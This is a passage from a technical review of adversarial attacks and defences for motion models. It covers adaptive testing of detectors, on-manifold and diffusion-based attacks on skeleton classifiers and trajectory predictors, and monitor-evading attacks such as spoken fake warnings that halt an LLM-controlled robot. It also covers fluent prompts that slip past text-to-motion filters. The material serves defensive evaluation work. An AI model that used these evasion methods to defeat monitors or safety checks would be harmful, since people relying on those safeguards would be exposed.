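Some of the detectors in the 2017 study failed even without an adaptive attack. One had caught 99% of simple attacks, but against a stronger attack that was not designed to evade it, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, with a false positive rate of 28%. Another detector flagged images whose internal features were unlike those of the training data. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial images looked more normal by this measure than the originals.

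One detector, which flagged unusual patterns in images of handwritten digits, seemed to work because attacks tended to alter border pixels that are almost always blank in clean images. The difference it relied on disappeared on CIFAR-10. A detector for motion data could make the same mistake with a joint angle that never varies in one laboratory's recordings.

The most durable of the ten detectors ran the classifier many times with parts of it randomly switched off and flagged images whose labels varied. It still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, and would have looked fairly strong if they had stopped there. They then changed the objective so that the attack had to work on many random versions of the classifier at once, and 98% of attacks succeeded. On CIFAR-10, the changes to the images had to be about five times as large as without the detector, but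 people still couldn't see them.

The 2018 study's main finding was that many defences interfere with the attacker's gradient without making the model more robust. Athalye and colleagues call this effect obfuscated gradients. It can come from steps with no usable gradient, from randomness, or from long chains of computation in which the gradient becomes vanishingly small or extremely large.

PixelDefend, one of the seven defences that Athalye and colleagues broke, is similar to the motion purifiers described earlier. It used a generative model to move each image back towards the training data. Its designers reported 46% accuracy under attack and considered an attack on the whole system impractical because the chain of computation was so long. Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradient and reduced accuracy to 9%.

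The attacks did not break the two remaining defences, both forms of adversarial training. The stronger one kept 47% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, so it still misclassified about half of them.

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some kind of adaptive test, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen defences they examined. Designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others had used attacks that maximised a quantity that could rise without the attack succeeding. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, and designers confirmed the results for all but one of the defences.

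None of the four studies drew a random sample, so the failure rate of 34 in 36 may not apply to defences in general. However, Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences to cover a wide range of ideas and published results for all of them. Attackers may also have fewer ways to alter motion than images, because physical limits rule out many changes. This possibility is a reason to run adaptive tests on motion defences rather than assume they will pass.

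### The record since 2021

More recent work mostly confirms the pattern. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness. It reports that adversarial training is still effective, but less so for large models, and that it protects poorly against kinds of attack not used in training and reduces accuracy on clean inputs.

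The same problem has appeared in privacy defences. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) covers attacks that try to reconstruct a model's training data. Most of the defences leaked substantially more once the researchers adapted the attack to them.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a possible exception, a defence that misleads attackers who repeatedly query a model and use its scores to improve their input. It distorts the scores in a consistent direction, so averaging many queries does not remove the error. It held up better than two earlier defences against two adaptive attacks, but two attacks are a fairly small test, and the result covers only attackers who rely on those scores.

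Another response is to train the detector on attacks that try to evade it, as in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024). Retraining produces a new defence, so the tester has to design and run the adaptive attack again.

Designing these attacks takes skill, and Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody could automate the process. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking language-model agents to break 51 implementations of image defences. The best agent broke 21% of them. AI agents have become much more capable since then, so a defender can reasonably use one to look for weaknesses, but a skilled person should still try if the agent fails.

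### Signs that the attack is at fault

When an attack fails, either the defence is strong or the attack is weak. Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a weak attack:

- One large gradient step does more damage than many small ones.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box attack.
- Random changes cause failures that the gradient attack did not find.
- A larger budget does not increase the damage.
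- An attack with no limit on its budget still fails.

The first sign of a problem with Sabre, a defence for image classifiers, was that its accuracy in the original tests was higher after 100 attack steps than after one. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that correcting one line of Sabre's code was enough to break the defence.

White-box and black-box attacks on motion models can do about equally well when there are few numbers to search, as Zhang and colleagues found for vehicles. A black-box result is therefore suspicious only if it is clearly better than the white-box result.

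The fourth sign appeared in the randomised-smoothing tests by Schumann and colleagues, where one smoothed predictor's error fell steadily as the attack budget rose.

An attacker with no limit on how much they can change a motion model's input could replace a recording of somebody walking with a clean recording of somebody sitting down. Even a perfect detector of off-manifold inputs would accept it, and the model would predict the wrong movement. If an unlimited attack does less damage than this, its search for adversarial inputs is not working.

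A test can show none of these signs and still be too weak, so it should include several different attacks. For image classifiers, many researchers use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that still appears in recent work such as *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). AutoAttack relies on scores for each class, so it won't run unchanged on a model that outputs positions. A test of a motion model could instead combine projected gradient descent from several starting points, a black-box search and attacks transferred from the undefended model.

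The tester should count the worst result for each clip across all attacks. Suppose three attacks each succeed on 30% of clips. If no two succeed on the same clip, an attacker who can choose among them succeeds on 90%, but averaging the three results would give only 30%.

Mistakes in the test can also make a defence look better than it is. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) found that many studies use mismatched models, unverified attack code or unequal amounts of computation.

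### How adaptive were the tests on generative trajectory predictors?

The comparison by Cao and colleagues is among the most useful tests of motion defences because it covers smoothing, detection and adversarial training on generative models. The table below gives their results for the smaller version of AgentFormer under the attack without physical limits, again as ADE in metres for the best of five sampled futures.

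| Defence | Clean | 0.5 m attack | 1 m attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.05 | 6.86 | 11.53 |
| Data augmentation | 2.32 | 5.54 | 9.32 |
| Smoothing in training and use | 3.07 | 5.67 | 9.31 |
| Smoothing in use only | 3.07 | 4.96 | 8.50 |
| Smoothing in training and use, with augmentation | 2.39 | 5.48 | 9.00 |
| Smoothing flagged inputs only | 2.28 | 5.91 | 9.85 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 2.78 | 5.44 | 9.20 |
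| Cao and colleagues' adversarial training | 2.11 | 3.69 | 3.82 |

With the 1-metre budget, the defences based on smoothing reduced the error by 15–26%, while Cao and colleagues' adversarial training reduced it by 67%. Small differences in the table may be noise. For example, smoothing only at inference requires no retraining, so its clean error should not depend on the attack budget, but the paper gives 2.97 metres in one set of tests and 3.07 in the other.

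The generator, AgentFormer, uses random latent codes that make the gradient noisy. Cao and colleagues adapted the attack by replacing these codes with their mean, which gave it a stable gradient to follow.

This change also explains most of the difference between the last two rows of the table. Ordinary adversarial training, which kept the random draws, left an error of 9.20 metres under the 1-metre attack. Training on the attack with the fixed code reduced the error to 4.35 metres, and other improvements reduced it to 3.82. Diffusion models usually have no single average code, so a tester would have to average gradients over many noise samples.

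Cao and colleagues also tried two attacks designed to change the model's internal representation of the scene. Both were weaker than attacks that targeted the prediction error directly. A large internal change may have little effect on the final path, so it is a poor measure of an attack's success, as Tramèr and colleagues warned.

It is much less clear that the attack was adapted to the defences. The paper does not mention computing gradients through the smoothing step, and the attack's objective has no term for avoiding the detector. The tests therefore do not show how well smoothing or detection works against an attacker who knows about it.

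The reductions of 15–26% are best read as upper limits, which leaves Cao and colleagues' adversarial training well ahead of smoothing.

The adversarial training result also needs further checks, because its error hardly rose when the attack budget doubled, which resembles one of the warning signs. The small rise may simply reflect Cao and colleagues training a separate model for each budget, as the clean errors suggest. They also showed that their attack had stopped improving by 20 steps. A black-box attack and a range of larger budgets on a single trained model would help settle the question.

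### What a report on a motion defence should include

A reader can judge a motion defence much more easily if the report gives:

- the model, dataset, frame rate and input format, and which inputs the defence covers;
- the attacker's goal and knowledge, any physical limits, and the budget in metres or degrees;
- every setting of the defence, including filter lengths, noise levels and detector thresholds, preferably with the code;
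- how the attack computed gradients through each step, and what replaced any step without a usable gradient;
- the number of random draws behind each gradient, and whether the draws were new at every step;
- the full attack objective, the values of λ that the tester tried and the error that counted as success;
- the number of attack steps and restarts, with results for a black-box attack and for random noise of the same size;
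- errors on clean and attacked inputs at several budgets, including an unlimited one, with the worst result for each clip;
- for a detector, the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% or lower, and the damage done by attacks it missed;
- the same tests on the undefended model, on an adversarially trained model and on the defence with each part removed in turn;
- results against non-adaptive attacks, if any, under a separate heading.

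## Adversarial inputs that stay on the manifold

An off-manifold detector can't catch an attacker who swaps one real recording for another, but a perturbation budget of a few centimetres rules out such a large change. Within that budget, an attacker may still find a change that misleads the model but keeps the motion plausible. Because the motion is already plausible, the detector won't flag it and a purifier that restores plausible motion won't correct it.

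Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, define such inputs for image classifiers. If a clean image has the label y, an altered version x̃ is an on-manifold adversarial example when

f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′

Here f is the classifier and p gives the true probability of each label. The classifier must mislabel the altered image, and y must still be the most likely label under p. Without the second condition, an attacker could redraw a handwritten 5 as a 6 and count the correct answer, "6", as a successful attack.

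Motion generators have no labels, so they need a looser definition of an on-manifold adversarial input. The altered input must be plausible, and it must change the model's output a lot while hardly changing what the right output would be.

To find on-manifold examples, Stutz and colleagues search the latent space of a generative model instead of changing pixels:

maximise L(f(D(z + c)), y) over all c with no entry larger than η

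where z is the latent code of the clean image, D is the decoder and η limits the change to the code. The decoder was trained on real images, so its outputs stay close to the manifold. Using a separate decoder for each class helps to keep the label the same.

### Simple attacks usually leave the manifold

Stutz and colleagues also measured how far ordinary gradient attacks move images off the manifold. For handwritten characters, they approximated the manifold around each test image from its 50 nearest neighbours. The attacked image was about as far from this surface as it was from the original image, so the attack had moved it almost straight off the manifold. On synthetic letters, for which they knew the exact manifold, projecting an attacked image back onto it almost always recovered the original. Attacks that stayed on the manifold were much harder to find than ordinary ones.

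This result favours detectors and purifiers. More training data made the on-manifold attacks less successful but hardly affected the ordinary ones, so the paper treats on-manifold attacks as generalisation errors, meaning mistakes on inputs of the same kind as the training data. A motion model trained on few people who limp could make such mistakes, and no off-manifold detector would fix them.

More recent work also supports detection. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that match images with text, such as CLIP. Assuming that clean embeddings spread unevenly across directions, it shows that an attacked image's embedding lies farther from a random clean one, on average, than the original image's does. The paper builds a detector on this result, using scores such as Mahalanobis distance, and reports high AUCs, including against adaptive attacks. Because the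 result is an average, it gives little assurance against the best input an attacker could find. But it suggests that a natural-looking input may still produce unusual activity inside the model, so a defender can check the model's internal features as well as the motion.

Attackers have reasons to stay near the manifold even when there is no detector. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026), which studies images rather than motion, considers an attacker who develops attacks on a substitute model. The off-manifold part of the change to the input tends to exploit quirks of the substitute and fails on the real target. The proposed attack suppresses that part with simple operations such as resizing the image, which defenders also use to clean inputs.

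Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Hard No-Box Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-Based Human Action Recognition*, apply a similar idea to skeletons. An ordinary gradient treats every frame as independent, which drags the motion off the manifold. Their version adds the effect that each frame has on the next:

new gradient at frame t − 1 = gradient at t − 1 + gradient at t × (change in frame t per change in frame t − 1)

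The last factor comes from a simple model of the motion's dynamics, fitted to the clip, which makes neighbouring frames tend to move together instead of jittering. The attacker needs no access to the target classifier, its training data or any labels. The altered motions were harder to notice and better at fooling other classifiers.

Off-manifold detection can still be worthwhile if it makes attacks harder or less damaging. The pose attack by Duan and colleagues did about a third less damage to predictions when speed, acceleration and bone length were constrained. Attacks designed from the start to produce natural motion aren't always less damaging.

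### Projecting an attack back to natural poses

BASAR is a black-box attack on action classifiers that needs only the label the classifier chooses. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack*, start from a clip that the classifier already puts in a different class, and work back towards the clip they want to disguise. They repeat three steps:

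1. Take a small random step to explore the boundary between the classes.
2. Move towards the original clip, keeping the label wrong.
3. Project the result onto the manifold by finding a nearby motion with the original bone lengths, joint angles within human limits and similar accelerations to the original.

BASAR changed the label of every clip in the main tests, but many of the altered clips were off the manifold, even by the paper's own criterion that every pose must respect bone lengths and joint limits. The table gives the share of altered clips that met this criterion when any wrong label counted as success. NTU RGB+D is noisier than HDM05, which contains high-quality motion capture.

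| Classifier | On-manifold share, HDM05 | On-manifold share, NTU RGB+D |
|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | 99.6% | 4.7% |
| FR-Head | 93.2% | 10.8% |
| SGN | 60.5% | 29.0% |
| CTR-GCN | 45.0% | 2.2% |
| MS-G3D | 0.1% | 0.9% |

The 100% success rate therefore overstates the threat to a system that also checks the skeleton. On HDM05, a check of bone lengths and joint limits should flag nearly every attack on MS-G3D and almost none on ST-GCN, so a defender can't know how well the check works without testing it on their own model. On NTU RGB+D, it might also flag many clean clips. When the attacker targeted a particular wrong label, the share of attacks that stayed on the manifold fell to 57% for ST-GCN on HDM05 and was below 3% for all three classifiers tested on NTU RGB+D.

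Without the projection step, none of the attacked HDM05 clips for ST-GCN, SGN or MS-G3D met the criterion, which agrees with the finding that simple attacks leave the manifold. Projection did not generally weaken attacks. When Diao and colleagues added it to Rays, an attack designed for images, the attack's success rate against SGN on HDM05 rose from 73% to 96%, and the on-manifold share rose from 61% to 94%.

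BASAR's main drawback is the number of queries it needs. When any wrong label would do, it needed between about 1,000 and 3,700 queries per clip on HDM05. Making MS-G3D output a chosen label on NTU RGB+D took about 23,000 queries and half an hour. A cloud service could notice that many queries, but an attacker with a copy of the classifier can run them privately.

### Training on natural and unnatural attacks

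To defend against BASAR, Diao and colleagues propose mixed-manifold adversarial training, which retrains the classifier on clean clips, on-manifold attacks and off-manifold attacks together:

loss = a × clean loss + b × on-manifold loss + c × off-manifold loss, where a + b + c = 1

They expected the on-manifold clips to act as extra training data and improve accuracy, and the off-manifold clips to improve robustness. The results for ST-GCN partly match this. Training on clean and on-manifold clips raised its accuracy on clean data from 87.2% to 90.6%, whereas training on clean and off-manifold clips lowered it to 85.3%, as one would expect if on-manifold attacks are generalisation errors. Both kinds of adversarial clip greatly improved robustness.

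The next table compares this defence with randomised smoothing and TRADES, an adversarial training method developed for images. Each cell gives accuracy on clean HDM05 clips, then accuracy under 200 steps of SMART, a white-box attack by Wang and colleagues that keeps accelerations close to those of the original clip.

| Classifier | Ordinary training | Randomised smoothing | TRADES | Mixed-manifold training |
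|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | 87.2% / 0.6% | 90.4% / 14.3% | 85.8% / 65.8% | 91.0% / 62.3% |
| MS-G3D | 94.4% / 1.5% | 93.4% / 39.6% | 90.0% / 84.3% | 93.8% / 84.8% |
| SGN | 94.1% / 22.6% | 93.2% / 32.8% | 91.2% / 36.5% | 93.9% / 48.4% |
| FR-Head | 93.4% / 4.9% | 92.3% / 71.8% | 93.0% / 76.3% | 93.2% / 75.9% |

Mixed-manifold training is clearly more robust than TRADES only for SGN. A more consistent advantage is that it barely reduces accuracy on clean clips. Under attack, it also beats randomised smoothing by a wide margin for three of the four classifiers.

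Some of the other results may be unreliable. With a second version of the defence, trained on BASAR's clips instead of SMART's, ST-GCN's accuracy was 47.5% after 50 attack steps and 92.6% after 200. Accuracy should not rise with more attack steps, and 92.6% is higher than the classifier's accuracy on clean clips, so either the attack or the reporting went wrong. The paper's adaptive test, which averages gradients over several samples, lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 2 percentage points. The accuracy listed for ST-GCN in that test is probably a misprint, because it is identical to SGN's and doesn't match the stated drop.

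The largest gap is that Diao and colleagues did not measure how often the full BASAR attack, with its natural poses, still fools the retrained classifiers. They left out the projection step in this test because the attack is more aggressive without it. To fool the retrained ST-GCN, this version had to change bone lengths by 48% on average, compared with 0.7% before retraining. A bone-length check would catch that immediately, so the training and the check complement each other well.

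### Vehicle paths with gentle accelerations

BASAR attacks classifiers, which can switch labels after a tiny change to an input near a decision boundary. A predictor's output usually changes gradually, so it might be less vulnerable to plausible adversarial inputs. *SA-Attack* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two vehicle trajectory predictors, Trajectron++ and Grip++.

Their white-box attack first searches for a path that misleads the predictor, moving each position by up to a metre without checking whether a car could drive it. It then simulates a car that follows this path by steering towards a point a set distance ahead, with a limit on how quickly it can turn the wheel. The simulated car can't reproduce sharp kinks, so it traces a smoother path that also joins up with the real car's later movement.

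Across five combinations of predictor and dataset, SA-Attack raised average displacement error (ADE) by 120%. For Trajectron++ on Apolloscape, ADE rose from 1.00 to 4.28 metres. Acceleration never exceeded 1.8 m/s², whereas about 10% of the paths from the earlier attack by Zhang and colleagues exceeded 6 m/s², roughly the limit for an ordinary car. A rule that rejected anything above 6 m/s² would therefore catch about a tenth of the older attacks and none of the new ones. Despite its smoother paths, SA-Attack increased errors on nuScenes at least as much as the older method. Yin and colleagues did not test a detector, so a learned one with access to the road and surrounding traffic might still detect the attack.

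### Altering a motion with a diffusion model

The strongest attack on human motion classifiers so far comes from *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, June 2026). The attack uses a diffusion model that has learned what motion looks like for each label in a dataset.

The attack picks a wrong label at random. At each iteration, it adds noise to the original clip and the altered one, then denoises both by one step, using the correct label for the original and the wrong label for the altered clip. The difference between the two results determines the next change to the altered clip. The attack uses no gradients from the classifier and runs it only to decide when to stop.

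The main tests used 100STYLE, a high-quality dataset of people moving in 100 styles, and four classifiers defended by randomised smoothing. The table gives averages over the four classifiers. The Fréchet distance here compares accelerations with those of real motion, and a lower value means a closer match.

| Attack | Success rate | Fréchet distance | Time per clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative gradient attack | 79% | 166 | 18 seconds |
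| SMART | 34% | 206 | not given |
| Diffusion attack | 100% | 20 | 1.7 seconds |

The altered clips also had a frequency spectrum close to that of real motion, so a low-pass filter mild enough to preserve real movement would probably preserve the attack too. On HDM05 the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time, again with a much lower Fréchet distance than the gradient attack. On the noisy NTU RGB+D dataset, the gradient attack had the lower distance (3.7 against 10.5), which Chang and colleagues attribute to noise in the recordings masking the noise that the gradient attack adds.

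Randomised smoothing gave even less protection than the table suggests. When SMART averaged its gradients over the random noise, its success rate against one classifier rose from 43% to 81%. Much of the apparent protection was therefore due to the original attack not being adapted to the defence.

The simple bone-length rule might do better. The diffusion attack changes joint positions directly and does not enforce bone lengths, which still varied about a fifth as much as under the gradient attack. If bone lengths are fixed in the clean recordings, the rule could catch some of these clips. The attacker could then reset the bone lengths at the end, but this might weaken the attack.

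### Did the movement itself change?

The diffusion attack pushes a clip towards another label using a model of motions with that label. If it turns one style of walking into another, the new label is correct and the attack has not fooled the classifier. Neither the success rate nor the Fréchet distance can rule this out, because replacing the clip with a real recording of another style would also change the label nearly every time and give an excellent Fréchet distance. The paper limits the attack to 2,000 steps but sets no maximum distance, and its results tables omit how far the joints moved.

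Chang and colleagues also ran the attack without consulting the classifier until the end, and it still changed the label 97.5% of the time across the four classifiers. Perhaps all four share the same weaknesses, but we would also expect this result if the attack had really changed the style.

The user study is only weak evidence that the diffusion attack's changes were subtle. Participants saw a mixture of original and altered clips that had started with the same label, and picked the ones they thought had been attacked. They were worse at spotting the diffusion attack than the others. A clip in an obviously different style might have stood out, but participants weren't asked which style they saw, so the study doesn't settle whether the attack changed it.

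Diao and colleagues showed 50 people clips altered by BASAR, each with the original label and the one the classifier had chosen, and asked which fitted better. People chose the original label 79.6% of the time overall, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 88% for attacks on ST-GCN but only 67% for SGN, which took much larger changes to fool. BASAR's attacks therefore mostly met the second condition in Stutz and colleagues' definition, but a good share of the "successes" against SGN may have changed the action itself. The study did not include unaltered clips, so some of the wrong answers may have occurred only because bare skeletons are hard to read.

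Diffusion-based attacks on images raise the same question. In *NatADiff* (2025), the features of altered images clustered between those of the true class and those of the attacker's target class, and an image halfway between two classes may not have a single right label.

An on-manifold attack on a trajectory predictor is a feint. For example, a car drifts smoothly to the left for two seconds and then carries straight on. The sensors have recorded a real movement, and although the predictor wrongly forecasts a lane change, a careful human driver might do the same. SA-Attack measures errors against what the car did next, so its results mix faults in the model with deception that would fool anyone. A better test would show people the same altered histories and compare their forecasts with the model's. If people do much better, the model has a fixable weakness; otherwise, the remaining defence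 is to drive cautiously.

### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

Any given detector will always miss some attacks. Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that building a better detector can't be much easier than building a model that needs no detector.

Suppose a classifier with a detector handles every change up to a distance ε, either by giving the right label or by rejecting the input. It also accepts clean inputs and labels them correctly. Tramèr converts this system into a classifier that never rejects anything and gets the right label for every change up to ε/2:

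1. If the detector accepts the input, return the label.
2. If it rejects the input, search within ε/2 for any input that it accepts, and return that input's label.

The search always finds an accepted input, because the clean original lies within ε/2 of the perturbed input. It may find a different input first, but that input is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. The system either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of the original, so the label it gives the accepted input must be right.

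The result halves the distance, and it holds only if the distance measure obeys the triangle inequality (going from A to C directly is never longer than going through B). This rules out some measures, such as the size of a visible patch. The search can also be so slow for images that nobody could run the new classifier, even though it exists in theory.

Even so, the proof is useful for checking claims. Tramèr argues that a lack of data, rather than computing power, limits robust classifiers, so it would be surprising if even an impractically slow one far outperformed the rest. He checked 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One detector's claimed accuracy of 75% implied a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes half as large, where the best real classifier reached 30%. Another detector's claimed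 robustness covered changes larger than the typical distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest example of a different digit, so an attacker could replace one digit with another. Most of the 14 had never been tested against an adaptive attack.

The proof covers class labels, but the same steps seem to work for motion if "the right label" is replaced with "within half a metre of the right path". If a car predictor with a detector can handle every shift of up to 20 centimetres, there would then also be a predictor that handles shifts of up to 10 centimetres without ever flagging an input. This assumes the right path stays the same for every altered history within the budget, which is reasonable for small shifts but not for a feint.

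Applied this way, the argument gives a rough test for claims about motion detectors. Cao and colleagues' adversarial training left the smaller AgentFormer with an ADE of 3.69 metres under a half-metre attack. A claim that a detector kept the same model's error below 2.5 metres against every one-metre attack it let through would imply that a predictor could keep its error below 2.5 metres under half-metre attacks without flagging any inputs. Such a claim would need very good evidence. The comparison is weaker than it is for images, because few people have tried to build robust motion predictors and the best result so far may be easy to beat.

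The slow search may also be less of a problem for vehicles, because a car's history in Apolloscape is short enough for Zhang and colleagues' black-box attack to search. A defender could use a similar search to replace a flagged history with a nearby one that the detector accepts. This defence would be only as reliable as the detector, since a plausible but misleading history would still pass.

### Fluent prompts

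Text-to-motion models have the same problem with fluent prompts like ALERT-Motion's, which a filter for strange text would let through. Here too, which component has failed depends on what the prompt means. If a prompt describes a kick in roundabout words and the generator produces a kick, the generator has followed the prompt correctly, and the filter that was supposed to block kicks has failed. If the prompt describes something else but the generator produces a kick, the generator is at fault. A tester can separate these cases by asking people to read each prompt, without seeing the motion, and say what movement they expect.

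Tramèr's proof does not apply directly to ALERT-Motion. The proof halves the distance between a clean input and an altered one, but ALERT-Motion can use any wording sufficiently unlike an honest description of the target, so there is no clean prompt to measure from. The proof would apply to an attacker who may replace up to, say, four words of a given caption, because the number of replaced words obeys the triangle inequality. A detector that handled every four-word change would then imply a generator that handled every two-word change. Chen and colleagues found that synonyms sharply reduced quality, which suggests that ordinary text-to-motion models are far from handling every such change.

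## Acting on a flag and checking the output

Some adversarial inputs pass every input check because they look like ordinary movement or read like ordinary English. Checking the generated motion can still catch some of the harm they cause. The builder also has to decide how the system responds to flagged inputs, and a poor response to a false alarm can do more damage than a small attack.

### What a system can do with a flagged input

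The simplest response to a flag is to refuse the input. A text-to-motion service can reject a prompt and let the user reword it, which delays an honest user by a few seconds. Refusal works badly for continuous inputs, because a robot in mid-stride or a car in traffic has to keep moving whether or not the latest positions are reliable.

Cleaning only the flagged inputs keeps the system running and leaves most clean inputs unchanged. Zhang and colleagues found that smoothing only the flagged car paths reduced accuracy on clean inputs much less than smoothing every path. However, the protection depends on how well the cleaning step works, and smoothing removed little of the error that their attack caused.

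A robot can also fall back to a safe pose. SafeFlow, the humanoid system by Cho and colleagues, replaces the user's command with the prompt "stand" and moves the target pose smoothly to a fixed standing position. No pose is safe everywhere. Standing still is dangerous in the path of a forklift, and a car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash.

Reusing an earlier prediction avoids the stop. If the system has just forecast a person's movement, it can use that forecast in place of the suspicious reading. The forecast soon becomes outdated, and the system won't detect if the person changes direction in the meantime.

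Asking a person suits slow decisions, such as whether a robot should carry out an unusual command. A remote operator can't help a car that has to react within a second. People also stop taking alarms seriously when too many are false.

False alarms hurt performance even when nobody is attacking. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested a monitor that rejects driving plans likely to make the journey impossible to complete. On random trips without any faults, it wrongly rejected 1% to 11% of plans, depending on how far ahead it checked. At the two settings with the most false rejections, the car averaged 1.5 fallbacks and completed 83% and 67% of its trips. These percentages suggest only about six trips per setting, so they are rough.

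### Attackers who want the alarm to go off

An attacker who only wants to stop a robot can try to set off its alarm. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, studied this in a simulated home robot controlled by a language model that also receives a transcript of nearby speech. Short phrases that sounded like safety warnings often made the robot stop, and the attacker needed no access to the model.

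Steinberg and Gal then instructed the models to be more sceptical of what they heard. With the strictest instructions, the robot came to a full stop far less often. With some models, however, it kept pausing to acknowledge the warnings or called a person for no reason, and it also ignored real hazards. This controller picks actions from a list rather than generating motion, but detectors face the same trade-off. Raising a detector's threshold makes false alarms harder to trigger but lets more real problems through.

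One recommendation is to put safeguards outside the language model, such as verifying who is speaking before the words reach it, or having separate hardware handle emergency stops. A system that tracks people could similarly check a suspicious pose against a second, independent sensor.

*ConfGuard* (2026) examines false-alarm attacks on agents that schedule machine maintenance. Its monitor reduced the success rate of a simple attack, which applied the same change to every input, from 100% to 14%. A patient attacker who planned each step afresh and stayed within the range the monitor accepted still succeeded 64% of the time. The monitor compared new readings with recent history, which the attacker had already influenced. Motion systems that adapt their thresholds to recent data could have the same weakness.

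A builder can make false alarms less useful to an attacker by making the response stronger as evidence accumulates. One flag might make a robot slow down, and only a run of flags would make it stop. The attacker then has to keep up the attack for longer to stop the robot, which gives the operator more time to find the cause.

### Replacing flagged poses with earlier predictions

*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a robot arm work beside a person and has a built-in response to flags. Two cameras film the person, and software combines the two views into a 3D pose with 13 joints. A motion predictor uses the last 50 poses (two seconds) to forecast the next ten (0.4 seconds).

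One monitor checks the camera image and another checks the pose history. Both use the gradient of the output with respect to the model's parameters rather than its input. They measure how much the output would change under small parameter changes that the training data did little to rule out. A high score means training gives little reason to trust the output.

Rejecting every flagged pose would be very disruptive. If the monitor rejects 5% of poses and the predictor needs 50 valid ones in a row, the share of predictions it blocks is

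1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92.3%

Thumm and colleagues replace each flagged pose with the one the system had predicted for that moment. The system accepts a new forecast only if the pose history passes its own check and the last three poses came from the cameras. Otherwise, it keeps using the old forecast, which runs out after 0.4 seconds. Without the three-pose rule, the predictor could keep making forecasts from its own output indefinitely.

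The 92.3% figure is calculated as if flags were independent, but in practice they cluster. On recordings from Human3.6M, requiring all 50 poses to be valid blocked only 16.6% of pose histories, even though the researchers had set the monitors to flag about 10% of calibration data. Requiring only three valid poses reduced this to 12.6%, the 24% reduction in interruptions that the paper reports. Average prediction error rose by 1.9%. The benefit is modest because many runs of flags last too long for the method to bridge. The 24% comes from these recordings, although the paper's introduction refers to interruptions "in real-world operation".

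### Conformal prediction sets and the robot shield

The system also uses conformal prediction to estimate how wrong each forecast might be, because a single predicted position isn't enough to keep a robot clear of a person's arm. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's output into a region with a chosen probability of containing the true answer.

The method needs a set of calibration examples that the model has not trained on. For each joint and each future time step, Thumm and colleagues calculate a score for every example:

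score = distance between true and predicted position / predicted standard deviation

The standard deviation is the one in the joint's most uncertain direction. They then choose a number α that is at least as large as 99.99% of the scores, with a small correction for the size of the calibration set. The prediction set is a sphere around the predicted position:

radius = α × predicted standard deviation

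If α is 6 and the model predicts a standard deviation of 4 centimetres, the radius is 24 centimetres.

The spheres go to SARA shield, a safety layer for the robot arm. Before each control step, the shield plans one more step of the intended movement followed by a braking manoeuvre. It calculates all the space the arm could occupy until it stops and all the space the person could occupy in that time. If the two don't overlap, the arm takes the step. Otherwise, it follows the last plan that passed, which ends in a stop. The proof of safety depends on the person staying inside the predicted space.

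The median sphere had a volume of 0.090 cubic metres, equivalent to a radius of about 28 centimetres. A standard safety model, which assumes that people may move at up to 2 m/s in any direction, gave 0.686 cubic metres, a radius of about 55 centimetres. Smaller spheres let the robot work closer to people without stopping.

Thumm and colleagues also estimated how often the robot would hit somebody after the shield had approved a movement. They placed failed predictions at random around a simulated robot 265 billion times and found four such collisions. From this they calculated, with 99.999% confidence, that there would be at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. This is just inside the limit for a safety level common in collaborative robotics, although certification also requires other measures, such as protection against hardware faults. The tests excluded movements faster than 2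 m/s, so they don't cover a quick swing of the arm.

The monitors contributed almost nothing to this result. Excluding flagged inputs removed only 2 of 436 failed predictions and hardly changed the estimated failure rate. The monitors might matter more in unfamiliar conditions, which the recordings did not include.

### Why an attacker can break the guarantee

Conformal prediction assumes that test data and calibration data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. With 9,999 calibration scores, a new example from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 10,000th, so it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring highest. An attacker searches for an input that scores above all the others instead of drawing one at random, so the calculation no longer applies.

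Under the formula for the radius, an attacker can do this either by increasing the prediction error or by making the model overconfident, which shrinks the sphere. The failure rate per hour has another weakness: it assumes that bad predictions are no more likely when the person is close to the robot, but an attacker would wait until then to attack.

Exchangeability can also fail without an attacker. The spheres should have missed the true position 0.01% of the time, but they missed it 0.016% of the time. The calibration data came from one person and the test data from another, which probably explains the difference.

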